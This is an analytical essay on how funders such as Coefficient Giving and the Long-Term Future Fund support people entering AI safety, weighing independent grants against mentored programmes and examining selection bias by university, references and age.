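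Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in similar fields and still had to seek other grants, especially from the NIH. HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would have shown very little. The researchers used each scientist's publications, funding and other characteristics to estimate the chance that HHMI would appoint them. Removing people with no good match left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

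The researchers then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators. In their preferred estimate, each winner's weight was proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the estimated chance of appointment, so a winner with a 50 percent chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, which removed the effect of any fixed difference in ability.

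HHMI support increased the number of papers by an estimated 39 percent, the number among the most-cited 5 percent in the life sciences by 55 percent, and the number in the top 1 percent by 97 percent. The last estimate is imprecise, with a standard error compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 20 percent to more than 200 percent.

HHMI investigators also failed more often than the prize winners, publishing about 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. This is some of the best evidence in the study that the funding itself had an effect, because merely picking the most talented scientists would not be expected to produce more flops. The investigators also changed subject more. The keywords on their papers from before and after the appointment overlapped about 10 percent less than those of the prize winners.

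Azoulay and colleagues published the study in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011. It is observational, and they accept that HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. Money may also explain part of the result, since HHMI investigators had large research budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. HHMI offers freedom, long appointments, tolerance of failure and expert feedback together, so the study can't show how much freedom alone would achieve.

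The scientists are an imperfect comparison for people entering AI safety. Before appointment, the HHMI investigators had published an average of 33 papers, 17 of them among the most-cited 5 percent, and had received about $1.5 million in NIH funding. They ran their own laboratories, whereas Clymer was on leave from an undergraduate degree. Elite panels had also chosen the prize winners for their promise as individuals, so the study compares ways of funding scientists whom experts had already identified. It offers no evidence that a funder can identify such people from a short form and some references, as the Century Fellowship required. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to scientists in general.

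The Century Fellowship also lasted only two years, while even the short grants in the study typically lasted three. The HHMI investigators and the matched prize winners published at similar rates for the first three years after appointment, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. If AI safety research works similarly, two years was too short to see the benefit. Five years of the fellowship's basic package in the US would have cost about $620,000 per person, which is a lot to spend on someone with no track record.

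HHMI did not give money unconditionally, either. It ended about 15 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remainder at the second, when a scientist's recent output counted for much more. The two-year proposal, with its experienced judges and continuing mentorship, is much closer to this system than unconditional funding is. Azoulay and colleagues point out that HHMI's feedback takes up a great deal of leading scientists' time and might get worse if the programme grew much larger, and the proposal would face the same limit.

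## The case for supervision, and how independent work has turned out

The Howard Hughes investigators had run their own laboratories before the institute freed them to change topics, and leading scientists still gave them detailed criticism. Someone new to AI safety on a six-month grant may have no research experience in the field and nobody who has agreed to read their work. Several people who run training programmes or give out grants therefore think most newcomers would do better in a job or a mentored fellowship.

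### What can go wrong when someone works alone

The physicist in the earlier example has to choose a research question while she is still learning what the field's questions are. Experienced researchers know which problems several people have already tried and failed to solve, and which published results their colleagues distrust, but they don't write much of this down. One researcher who benefited from early-career funding later said he had spent too long looking for new ideas while misunderstanding the main constraints on a solution, which a supervisor might have explained to him in the first week.

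Mistakes waste more work when feedback comes late. Suppose the physicist introduces a bug in month two that makes her interpretability method look better than it is. A supervisor who saw her graphs every week might notice within days. Working alone, she may not find out until she publishes in month six, after she has spent the grant and built four months of work on the bug. If nobody comments on her blog post, she may not find out even then, because she can't tell whether it was wrong, dull or unread.

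Colleagues also catch errors in passing, mention jobs and make it easier to keep going after a bad month. The physicist's budget includes $1,800 for a desk in a shared office, but if the other tenants are web designers, they will be company for her but won't be able to offer useful criticism. AI safety offices solve this problem for people who can get into one. Before Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, Ryan Kidd of MATS, the mentored fellowship, described the existing offices as overflowing.

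Supervision also provides accountability. Career grant recipients commit their time to the funder but don't promise results, so nobody is responsible for noticing when a two-week detour has lasted six weeks. Most of this drift is honest, but some applicants may want a grant because nobody will check on them. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, used 30 percent below industry pay as a guide for stipends, partly to discourage people who expected little supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress.

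Access to computing and models limits which questions a person can study. With $1,500 for cloud computing, the physicist can experiment on a small open model. Her interpretability work requires a model's internal weights. The companies with the most capable models generally let outsiders send prompts but keep the weights private, so she can't easily check whether her finding holds for the systems that worry her most. An employer or fellowship may have shared hardware and, occasionally, an arrangement with a developer.

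Finally, employers may not be able to judge what she produces. Her write-up has no referee and no co-author they know, and she has no supervisor to say how much of it was her own work. If she reports a negative result, they can't easily tell whether it is sound or she ran the experiment badly. According to Kidd, MATS alumni worried most about passing the coding tests at AI companies, then about publishing peer-reviewed papers at leading machine learning conferences, which they needed for research jobs and the best PhD programmes. Their next concerns were further mentorship and contact with collaborators. Six months of working alone could improve her coding but is a poor way to get a first conference paper.

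### The price of having a supervisor

A PhD seems to solve most of these problems. It offers three to five years of funding and at least some mentorship, and the supervisor gains when the student publishes well and gets a good job. A student with a relaxed supervisor may have time to try two or more risky research agendas.

Some alignment researchers think this is the wrong sort of supervision for finding new approaches. Supervisors need publications, so students learn to choose problems that produce conference papers, and a student who spends two years confused about a fundamental question looks like a failure. One sceptic went through a public list of academics interested in existential risk from AI and guessed that, of the dozen or so professors he knew something about, only one or two would happily support exploratory work. He admitted he could be wrong and asked for more data. He also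 objected to the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, which funds doctoral work on AI existential safety, because it asks for a technical specification of the research, and applicants can't specify ideas they haven't had yet.

The objection is reasonable for the few people trying to find a wholly new approach to alignment. It matters much less for the physicist, who wants a job building and testing interpretability tools. Learning to choose a tractable problem and defend a paper would help her get that job.

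### Ryan Kidd's argument for organisations

Kidd believes most projects and researchers have more impact in a highly effective organisation than through independent research. He was responding to a plan by Meridian, a research centre in Cambridge, for a one-week bootcamp on writing grant proposals. He supported Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety proposals but hoped more of the money would go to organisations that could hire people and grow. He asked where the successful applicants would work, who would mentor them during the project, and who would employ them afterwards.

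He thought MATS alumni did not need better proposals. On average, 81 percent of those who applied had obtained grants from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, or equivalent contracts with AI companies, for independent research after the programme. MATS staff help fellows with their applications, and every fellow has to write a research plan that also serves as a grant proposal. MATS used to require fellows to have outside funding to join its extension programme, which gives them more time to finish their research.

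Kidd's 81 percent average is the share of applicants from MATS who got funding. Funders decide before the research is done, so the figure can't show whether the research was any good. It is evidence that MATS alumni can convince a small group of grantmakers, with a good deal of help. It also leaves out everyone who didn't apply. In one round, reportedly fewer than half of all MATS fellows received funding for independent research, which is compatible with Kidd's average. If 58 out of 100 fellows apply and 47 succeed, 81 percent of applicants get funding but only 47 percent of the cohort does.

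Kidd helps run a mentored fellowship, so he has an interest in promoting mentorship, though he also sees what happens to fellows after they leave. He acknowledges that there are far too few jobs, which limits how many people can follow his advice. Meridian's organisers replied that independent projects let people do research while full-time positions are scarce. They also planned to give successful applicants desks and continuing mentorship, which would address some of Kidd's concerns.

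An independent grant should be compared with what the person would otherwise do, which often isn't a job in AI safety. Thomas Larsen reasoned this way when he evaluated Joseph Bloom's application to the Long-Term Future Fund to study circuits inside decision transformers, a type of neural network. Larsen encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organisations because he thought people were generally more productive there. But he recognised that the jobs were very competitive, and if Bloom didn't get one, paying him to work independently seemed to Larsen like a great use of money.

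### Funding unproven people as a bandit problem

The bluntest case for raising the bar came from a MATS alumnus who had benefited from early-career support. He called the decision a *bandit problem*, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with limited coins faces several machines and doesn't know how often each one pays out. Each pull may win money and also gives the gambler some information about that machine. The gambler has to try the machines enough to avoid missing a better one, without wasting too many coins on the bad ones.

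For a grantmaker, the machines are different ways to spend money, such as stipends for unproven individuals or places on a fellowship. The alumnus argued that grantmakers had already funded many such stipends, especially through the Long-Term Future Fund, and that no field-changing research had come of them yet. Grantmakers had always known that success was unlikely, so he thought these results should change their minds only a little. He wanted them to continue early-career support but set a higher bar for it. He also thought more people were now applying just for the money.

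Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder thinks the share of stipends to unproven people that lead to a major research result is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. After n stipends without a major result, the chance that the rate is 1 percent is 0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ).

| Stipends so far, none with a major result | Chance that the true rate is 1 percent | Major results expected from the next 1,000 stipends |
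|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 30 | 43% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 29% | 3.6 |
| 300 | 6% | 1.6 |

If the funder also knows that 1,000 fellowship places, at the same total cost, would produce four major results, it should start with the stipends. It should keep funding them after 30 failures, but move most of the money to the fellowship by 100 failures. It might still pay for some stipends, since there is a 29 percent chance that they are much the better option and funding more of them is the only way to find out.

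The calculation assumes that all the stipends were trials of the same intervention, which defenders of early-career funding deny. They say that a fair test of promising young researchers would need at least two years of funding and some mentorship from experienced people, and that most past grants offered neither. If a six-month grant without a mentor almost never leads to a major result, no matter who receives it, then 100 failures of such grants are not evidence about two-year grants with mentors, and the estimate for those stays at 50 percent.

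The Long-Term Future Fund's grants partly support this reply. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund listed seven grants, totaling $461,480, explicitly for continuing research after MATS. Four lasted six months, and the others lasted three months, four months and a year. But at least one of the seven recipients had named mentors, and another planned to work with an established research team, so the complaint about mentorship doesn't apply to all of them. The fund also gave a few two-year grants, including $209,501 to John Burden for technical safety research.

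Supporters could also use this reply to excuse any number of failures, because they can always say that the next grant should be longer. A funder who tries two-year grants should decide at the start what would count as success and when to judge it. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, though. The MATS alumnus agreed that two-year funding with mentorship would be a great programme to run, but considered it a different intervention.

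His case for a higher bar has two other weaknesses. He had no statistics on the grants or their results, and relied on how many recipients he had met and what he knew of their work. A higher bar helps only if grantmakers can tell which applicants are more likely to succeed. If they can't, they will fund fewer people and get the same poor success rate.

The bandit argument applies least well to career grants, because most of them aren't supposed to produce major research. If the physicist publishes nothing and then gets a job testing models at a safety organisation, her grant has done what Coefficient Giving wanted. A funder that counted jobs would need far fewer grants to see results and would see them within a year or two, so it could learn much more quickly which grants worked.

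### What happened to the people who got grants

No systematic follow-up of career grants appears to be public, though a staff member has guessed that most recipients find paid positions in less than a year. The funder, Coefficient Giving, has published four success stories, and all four recipients spent time in an organisation or under supervision. Alexandra Souly worked with PhD students during her master's, then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley before joining what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman combined part-time study with work for a conservation non-profit and a Stanford institute. Bryce Cai's internship turned into a full-time job, and Cecil Abungu spent six months at each of two research institutes.

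These stories fit Kidd's view, but Coefficient Giving chose them, presumably because they turned out well. It has no profile of anyone who studied alone for six months, whether they then got a job or gave up. A profile of either kind would help more in judging the physicist's plan.

The Long-Term Future Fund made more grants for independent research, and its list of awards is much more detailed. Some of the cases are encouraging. Bloom, who received $50,000 for six months, later won more funding, and Anthropic mentioned his work in one of its interpretability updates. Habryka considered the grants to Alexander Turner among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner worked on power-seeking in AI and later on steering models through their internal activity. Habryka had never been excited by these research directions, but Turner's results persuaded him that he had been at least partly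 wrong. This is a point in favour of independence, because a manager with Habryka's opinions might have told Turner to work on something else.

Turner was already an experienced researcher when he received the largest of these grants, so his case is weak evidence about beginners. The fund's list also lacks the information needed to work out a success rate. It describes what people planned to do, and 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. An outsider could look up the named grantees, but would find those who stayed in the field much more easily than those who left.

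In 2023 a reader of the fund's payout report asked what proportion of its upskilling grantees were doing useful work in the field several years later. The fund had no public answer. Its informal checks suggested that the grants were often "pretty useful", and its managers thought people often moved into valuable work quickly. They were arranging evaluations, mostly with outside groups to reduce bias, and hoped to share results within a few months. None appears to have been published since. The fund awarded its first upskilling grant in early 2019, so a study could now cover seven years, but it may never be done because the fund is closing.

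The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, in line with the bandit argument, but it did so because it had less money, not because it had studied the results. The new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. Comparing how those grantees did with how the rest did would be a good test of whether a higher bar selects better people. If they did just as well, the fund's ratings were of little use in deciding borderline applications.

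The evidence for mentored programmes is also thinner than their popularity suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022 for an eight-week programme, and Caleb Parikh, who was running EA Funds, later reported that the vast majority of fellows described a positive experience. That doesn't show that the programme helped their careers. Even a high employment rate would be hard to interpret, because MATS turns away many qualified applicants and those it accepts would have better prospects than most even without the programme. Parikh also pointed out that MATS, unlike an internship, offers few natural routes into a managed job, and many fellows still went on to independent grants after this supervised work.

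### The funder turns to specialist partners

Coefficient Giving has never published an argument against independent work, but it has been handing small grantmaking over to organisations that can give recipients more attention. Open Philanthropy closed its university group programme and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, which specialises in building the AI safety field. It had already passed its funding for effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy still thought student organisers were doing extremely valuable work, but believed they had benefited from more active support than its own staff had been giving them. Kairos had a record of helping organisers and could provide both the support and the money.

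The joint review of career grants with BlueDot Impact, which began in May 2026, is a more limited change because Coefficient Giving kept control of the final decisions. BlueDot meets many potential applicants through its courses, so its staff may know things about them that a 250-word plan leaves out. Souly, for example, took a BlueDot course before her career grant. Neither organisation appears to have published the outcome of the joint review. It would be useful to know how often their reviewers disagreed and whether BlueDot's knowledge of applicants changed any decisions.

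BlueDot's own transition grants come with more oversight. Recipients must work on the transition full-time and send a short weekly update on what they produced, what they learned and their progress against their milestones. They talk regularly with a staff member to decide whether to continue, change or narrow their plan. At the end they write a report, and BlueDot may contact them later to improve its future decisions. It doesn't seem to have published results from these follow-ups.

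This deals well with drift. The physicist would have to explain after one week why she had abandoned her replication, so her six-week detour would probably end sooner. It is less likely to catch her bug, since the person checking on her progress may not be an interpretability researcher. BlueDot says it may introduce recipients to people with relevant expertise where that would help, but it does not promise each of them a research supervisor. BlueDot is also happy for a grant to lead to sustained independent work.

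BlueDot can also learn about people more cheaply through Rapid Grants, which pay for small projects, events and tests of an idea. BlueDot's *Grants* reports 1,359 of these awards totaling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each, so BlueDot can try out roughly 20 people for the price of one average transition grant. Even a modest finished project is better evidence for a larger award than a plan. For people who want company and instruction, BlueDot's *Programs* lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco with flights, housing and food covered. The next round starts in February 2027.

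Coefficient Giving has meanwhile revived something like the Century Fellowship, but for people with much more experience. Its *Navigators Incubator* pays participants their current salary, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they research a major problem and develop a plan for solving it. Participants can apply alone or in teams of up to three. They get advisers in their field, help from grantmakers, structured criticism from the rest of the cohort and access to a shared office. The first cohort will work on protecting advanced AI from theft, tampering and misuse, and Coefficient Giving wants applicants with backgrounds such as national security, machine learning security or work at a leading AI company.

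The incubator keeps the long, flexible support of the Century Fellowship and adds regular feedback and a clearer goal. Ideally, participants finish by pitching a project that could grow to $10 million or more. Joining doesn't guarantee project funding, but if there isn't a good project to fund, staff will help the participant find a job. Coefficient Giving expects most people to need about a year but offers up to two to give them financial security.

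Much more money is going to organisations that could hire or train people. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a blog post on new opportunities in AI safety, describes Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Jacob Tsimerman's new institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and have 30 to 100 by September 2027. In a separate round covering causes from global health to catastrophic risks, Coefficient Giving awarded $13,075,301 to 28 organisations that promote effective giving or help people into high-impact careers. That is more than the roughly $7.5 million Good Ventures reports for career grants from 2022 to mid-2025.

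If these organisations grow as planned, the shortage of jobs that Kidd described should ease, and fewer people will need to work alone. But beginners may not benefit for some time. Coefficient Giving's technical staff now supervise MATS fellows, but MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists co-authored safety papers, earlier mentorship programmes and jobs at safety organisations among the backgrounds they look for. The physicist has taken an introductory course and written one blog post, so she may need a few months of independent work before anyone will agree to supervise her.

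## Who receives the money: age, universities and networks

A newcomer who already knows people at a safety organisation can find a supervisor, or at least a referee, much more easily than the physicist can. People may therefore suspect that career funding goes mostly to young people from elite universities with friends in the field.

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of applicants or recipients by age, university, country or sex. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists the recipient of the 2022 round as "Scholarship (Various)". Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2021 round doesn't name any of the recipients, although they reviewed it before publication.

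Open Philanthropy has published some selection figures for other programmes, such as the number of applicants for the AI Fellowship's 2021 class. Bergal and Zabel reported in their 2022 announcement that Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 of the 78 student group organisers it had evaluated directly.

Privacy is a decent reason to withhold names. Asya Bergal, posting as abergal, wrote while she chaired the Long-Term Future Fund that several people had avoided applying because they didn't want a public report. Some applicants might, for example, worry about future employers or want help with their mental health. But she guessed that most grantees would agree to be included in broad, anonymous categories, which are all a breakdown requires.

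### A tally of the named recipients

The alternative is to count the people the funder has named. The table covers the eight Century fellows of 2022, the four career-grant recipients whom Coefficient Giving has profiled, and Ethan Alley, the 2019 scholar. It counts each person once and uses only facts from the funder's own biographies.

An "elite" university here is one that usually appears in the top 20 of world rankings, such as Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Columbia or University College London (UCL). People have a prior tie if they studied or ran a programme at one of these universities without the grant paying for it. Degrees that the grant paid for are in a separate column because the funder may have helped the person get to that university.

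| Group | People named | Prior tie to an elite university | Elite university only through the grant | No elite university named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century fellows, 2022 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Profiled career-grant recipients | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2019 scholar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The six Century fellows divide evenly between Oxford, Stanford and Columbia. Kuhan Jeyapragasan is counted under Stanford because he ran two organisations there, though Open Philanthropy's biography of him doesn't mention a degree. Counting only fellows who studied at these universities would give five of eight instead of six. The true number could be higher, because Isaac Dunn was finishing a PhD at a university his biography doesn't name.

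Robi Rahman was completing a master's at Harvard when he got his career grant, but Coefficient Giving's profiles show no earlier tie to an elite university for the other three. Alexandra Souly went to UCL and Cecil Abungu to Cambridge on grant money, and Alley's scholarship paid for his doctorate at MIT. Counting these three brings the total to ten of 13, but they may show the programme giving people access to elite universities as much as rewarding those who already had it. Some of them may already have had an offer when they applied, though, and staff could have counted that in their favour.

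None of the biographies gives an age. Several Century fellows were clearly near the start of their careers. Jack Ryan and Olivia Jimenez had graduated in 2022, and Joshua Clymer was on leave from his first degree. The profiled career-grant recipients may also have been young, but they weren't all coming straight from university. Souly had been a software engineer, Bryce Cai had co-founded a company, and Rahman had spent three years earning money to give away.

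The Century fellows also had strong connections to effective altruism. Jeyapragasan, Jimenez and Julia Karbing had each run an effective altruism group at Stanford, Columbia or Oxford, and Jimenez had been a guest manager at EA Funds.

The tally leaves out five people from an earlier biosecurity programme because that programme had nothing to do with AI. Good Ventures lists them as a doctoral student at Oxford, master's students at George Mason and Georgetown, and interns at research centres at Johns Hopkins and Cambridge. Neither master's student was at an elite university by the rule above.

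### Why the named recipients may mislead

The four profiles probably cover only a few percent of the career programme's recipients. If the average grant were about $63,000, as at BlueDot, the roughly $7.5 million reported for 2022 to mid-2025 would have paid for about 120 people. The real average is unknown, and grants for doctorates would raise it.

Coefficient Giving also presumably chose them to attract applicants. Staff may have favoured graduates of famous universities because their success stories are more impressive, which would exaggerate the concentration. They may equally have wanted to show a variety of backgrounds, which would understate it. Searching for people who mention a grant on their own websites would also give a biased sample, because those who stayed in the field have more reason to mention it than those who left. The eight Century fellows are a better sample of their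 programme, since they seem to be the whole 2022 cohort, but they are weak evidence about who receives career grants.

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) covers a larger group of people, chosen by the funder, who were doing longtermist work or interested in it. Of these, 61 percent had studied or were studying at one of the world's top 15 universities. For first degrees alone, the figure was 44 percent, against about 15 percent in a 2019 survey of the wider effective altruism movement. Rose called the respondents "fairly young" on average, and 39 percent had a doctorate or were working towards one.

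Many of these people may never have received or wanted a career grant, so the 61 percent figure isn't an estimate for grant recipients. It suggests that the people the staff knew and rated highly came disproportionately from a few universities, even by the standards of effective altruism. This matters if staff ask those people for advice about applicants.

### How concentration arises without a rule

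The criteria don't require an elite degree. Early-career eligibility favours younger people, and the programme's name included "early-career" until late 2023. Because the programme pays for graduate study, who it funds also depends on whom admissions committees accept. If those committees favour graduates of famous universities, a funder that supports people with places at good graduate schools will favour them too, even if its own staff never consider where applicants took their first degrees.

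The way the career grants are advertised narrows the pool of applicants. Coefficient Giving's career grants have been listed on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board, which mostly reaches people who already know about the movement. The funder has advertised other programmes more widely. In October 2021, for example, Bergal advertised the AI Fellowship on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list.

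The career programme's preference for people who have "deeply engaged" with catastrophic risk has a similar effect. The preference is sensible, but student groups are one of the places where people engage with these ideas, and not every university has one. Open Philanthropy's first example of what a Century fellow might do was to support student groups "at top universities". Money for groups at Oxford or Stanford produces more engaged students there, some of whom later apply for grants.

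In her half of a 2022 announcement with Bergal, Claire Zabel argued that most people working on longtermist projects had come to them through effective altruism's style of philosophical reasoning and had put a lot of effort into recruiting others the same way. She suspected this was habit, and doubted they would choose it as the best way to recruit if they were hearing a convincing case about AI risk for the first time. Plenty of people already think human extinction would be terrible and don't need a special philosophy to want to prevent it. A reviewer who looks for familiar signs of engagement could miss them.

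References may matter even more. In August 2022, Bergal described how heavily staff relied on them, but she was discussing the University Group Organizer Fellowship and the Century Fellowship, not career grants, and it is sometimes unclear which of the two she meant. Each application had one main evaluator from a team of five, whose advisers included other Open Philanthropy staff and organisations the team worked closely with. There was no formal referral system.

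Career grants may work similarly. One of the five evaluators, Bastian Stern, had investigated the 2021 early-career round, and Coefficient Giving reserves the right to consult outside advisers. But the listed application materials don't include references, so we can't assume that staff rely on them as heavily.

Relying on references can favour insiders even when staff don't intend it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average applicant deserves a score of 50 and the bar is 65. Two applicants each have a referee who would score them 75. Staff know the first referee well, so they give that score 80 percent of the weight and the average 20 percent, which makes 70. They have never heard of the second referee, so they give that score 40 percent and the average 60 percent, which makes 60. Only the first applicant gets the money, although the two may be equally good.

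The choice of adviser also matters. abergal wrote that for borderline AI policy grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, she often relied on people in the field, weighting their advice by how much she trusted their judgement. They disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so it made a big difference whom she asked. Open Philanthropy is a different funder, but an adviser's opinion could be just as decisive for a borderline applicant to its career grants.

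MATS's unsigned analysis *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* is a rare check on such references. A reference from an AI safety organisation was the type that best predicted whether MATS mentors would rank an applicant for a place. In an earlier cohort, the 32 fellows with such a reference later received an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the 54 without one. Fellows with a reference from an academic in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one.

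These gaps are small. Among 59 fellows with review scores, the scores explained about 18 percent of the variation in mentor ratings, and knowing whether someone had a safety-organisation reference explained no more of it. The reviewers had probably picked up the same information from the rest of the application. All of these fellows had already won places, so the result can't show how well references separate good applicants from bad ones across the whole pool. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the ratings also cover knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. People already in the field might be expected to do well on both.

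### Is an elite degree a good signal?

The main argument for considering an applicant's university is that it saves reviewers effort. A selective university has spent far more effort examining each applicant than a grantmaker can for a $27,000 award. The result is on the CV, and a reviewer who ignored it would lose information.

The argument for funding younger people is that they have more working years left, but it assumes that the work will last. Someone who enters the field at 22 and retires at 65 can work for 43 years, while someone who enters at 40 can work for 25. If advanced AI ends the need for this work in ten years, a 22-year-old who needs four years of training has six useful years. A 40-year-old security engineer who can retrain in six months has nine and a half. Other things being equal, a funder who expects AI to advance that quickly should prefer the engineer.

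Critics of treating an elite degree as a sign of talent reply that admission also reflects good schools, tutors, parents who know the system and the ability to pay. Plenty of able students never apply to Oxford or Stanford. Covarrubias, who started an effective altruism group at a university in Chile, later joined the staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He suspects this would have been impossible if the centre couldn't recognise talent outside top universities. He wrote as an employee and called himself biased, and the centre doesn't make these grants. Still, his case shows how a funder could overlook someone like him.

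Funding people from a narrow range of backgrounds could also damage the work. If applicants, referees and grantmakers went to the same few universities and read the same essays, they may share the same mistakes about AI. Even a bright recent graduate is also unlikely to have several of the skills Julian Hazell wanted in 2023, such as chip engineering and long experience in Washington.

Research on prestige doesn't settle the dispute. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) found that graduates of "Ivy Plus" universities (the Ivy League and a few similarly selective ones) were twice as likely as other applicants to get into a top-ten graduate programme. They were also much more likely to become assistant professors at one after their PhD. Since these students had already passed a demanding selection, the researchers could not reject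 the possibility that admissions committees were using the information fairly and efficiently.

However, both outcomes are decisions by other selectors, who may also prefer famous names, and neither measures research quality. Bai and colleagues also point out that a student may benefit from attending a selective university simply because committees then group them with highly skilled people. An equally able student elsewhere would lose out, even if the committees judged each group's average ability correctly.

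Hiding the university's name tests reviewers' behavior more directly. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (Hultgren et al., 2024) examines several years of a young investigator award. Applicants submitted a short technical proposal for the first stage, and concealing their institution reduced the advantage of those at prestigious ones. The name had therefore been influencing reviewers beyond what they saw in the proposals. It may still have been useful information, since a better laboratory might help a project succeed. Testing that would require following the research of the people chosen with and without blinding.

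None of this research measures whether a prestigious degree predicts good work in AI safety. On this evidence, grantmakers could fairly treat the degree as a weak signal for applicants who have nothing else to show, and give it very little weight for those who have a code repository or a serious piece of writing. Coefficient Giving's required materials include transcripts but no work samples, which makes this harder.

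### Whether the countermeasures work

Coefficient Giving accepts career-grant applicants from any country and particularly encourages women and people of colour to apply. In 2023 it explicitly opened the programme to people later in their careers. These changes are worthwhile, but they mainly affect who may apply. Eligibility doesn't help an engineer in Nairobi who never hears of the grant, or one who applies with a referee nobody in San Francisco knows. The Century Fellowship was also open worldwide, but Open Philanthropy couldn't sponsor visas.

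Bergal was willing to relax her standards on "truth-seeking" and understanding of the subject for student organisers whose group was in a geographically and culturally remote place. She reasoned that fewer people there would have encountered the ideas and that a better organiser was less likely to come along soon. There doesn't seem to be a published equivalent for career grants. Relaxing the standards would be harder to defend for a research grant, where weak understanding directly harms the work. Getting better evidence about unfamiliar applicants, for example through a short paid test, would help them without lowering the standards.

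The most useful data would be the numbers of applicants and recipients by career stage, country, university and sex, for the years before and after the 2023 changes. For example, if 60 percent of both applicants and recipients had attended elite universities, the concentration would come from who hears about the grants and applies, so hiding names from reviewers would do little. If elite graduates made up only 20 percent of applicants but 60 percent of recipients, they would be six times as likely to succeed as other applicants, and the selection process would need a closer look.

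A higher success rate could still reflect better applications. A study could check this by comparing recipients who only just qualified. If those from less famous universities went on to do better work than those from Oxford or Stanford, staff had probably held them to a higher standard. MATS already collects some of the data such a study would need. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* is meant to track applicants' sex, race and results over four cohorts, the last of which had a partly blinded review. Coefficient Giving could do something similar at little cost, though with perhaps 120 recipients since 2022, only large differences would show up clearly.

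## Whether a grant changes someone's career

When a funder is good at picking people, it is harder to tell whether its grants made a difference, because able, motivated applicants with sensible plans are also the most likely to get into AI safety without help. A programme can look successful because 60 out of 100 recipients end up working in the field, even if 45 of them would have done so without a grant.

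A grant can change a career to different degrees. Without one, the physicist in the earlier example might take an ordinary engineering job and never come back to AI safety, in which case the grant causes her to enter the field. Or she might save up and do the same six months of study later, in which case the grant only brings her entry forward. She might also enter at the same time either way but be better prepared with the grant. If she would work in the field for 30 years, causing her to enter adds 90 times as much work as bringing her entry forward by four months. Funders often describe both causing entry and speeding it up as helping someone move into AI safety.

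### What recipients say about their grants

All four people Coefficient Giving has profiled have gone on to relevant work. Alexandra Souly co-authored StrongREJECT, one of the first benchmarks for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. She now works at the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests leading models for signs of misalignment. Robi Rahman tracked the hardware and investment behind advanced AI at Epoch AI, a research organisation, then joined the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bryce Cai, now at SecureBio, built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins. Cecil Abungu is doing a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge and works for a programme that supports AI governance research in Africa.

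At least three grantees had decided to change direction before they got the money. Souly made up her mind after a safety course, and Cai did so partly through reading career advice. Rahman had been earning money to give away when he decided to work on AI. They may still have needed the grants to act on those decisions.

Cai is the only one of the four with a published estimate of what the grant changed. He thinks his move would otherwise have been "delayed by several months". Abungu said that without his second grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his PhD. That would have left him less time for research, but he doesn't suggest he would have given up on AI governance.

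Julian Hazell, who wrote the list of talent profiles for Open Philanthropy, also received a career grant himself. He describes its effect in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving. He thinks he would probably have ended up working in AI governance eventually, but that the grant and a fellowship at GovAI, a governance research organisation, made him useful much sooner.

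Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave Bergal a stronger endorsement of personal grants. Someone had handed him a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI in his first week of university in 2015, and he had studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, but he still worried about whether the move was financially responsible. A Long-Term Future Fund grant in 2022 resolved that worry, and he was encouraged that someone was willing to bet money on him. He called personal grants "super important", but he also said Apollo would not exist without MATS, where he had time to develop a research agenda and found his first colleagues. It is hard to divide the credit between the grant and MATS, and he might well have applied to MATS without the earlier grant.

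These accounts come from successful people whom a funder chose to feature, and three of the six work on AI policy or governance, which may be easier to enter gradually from another job. Even so, the two clearest accounts of what would have happened without a grant, from Cai and Hazell, both describe a delay.

An older programme has a more mixed record. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018), Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in June 2018 for MIRI to help programmers and other technical people retrain. Open Philanthropy said when it announced the grant that MIRI planned to give each person a stipend, structure and guidance for three to six months.

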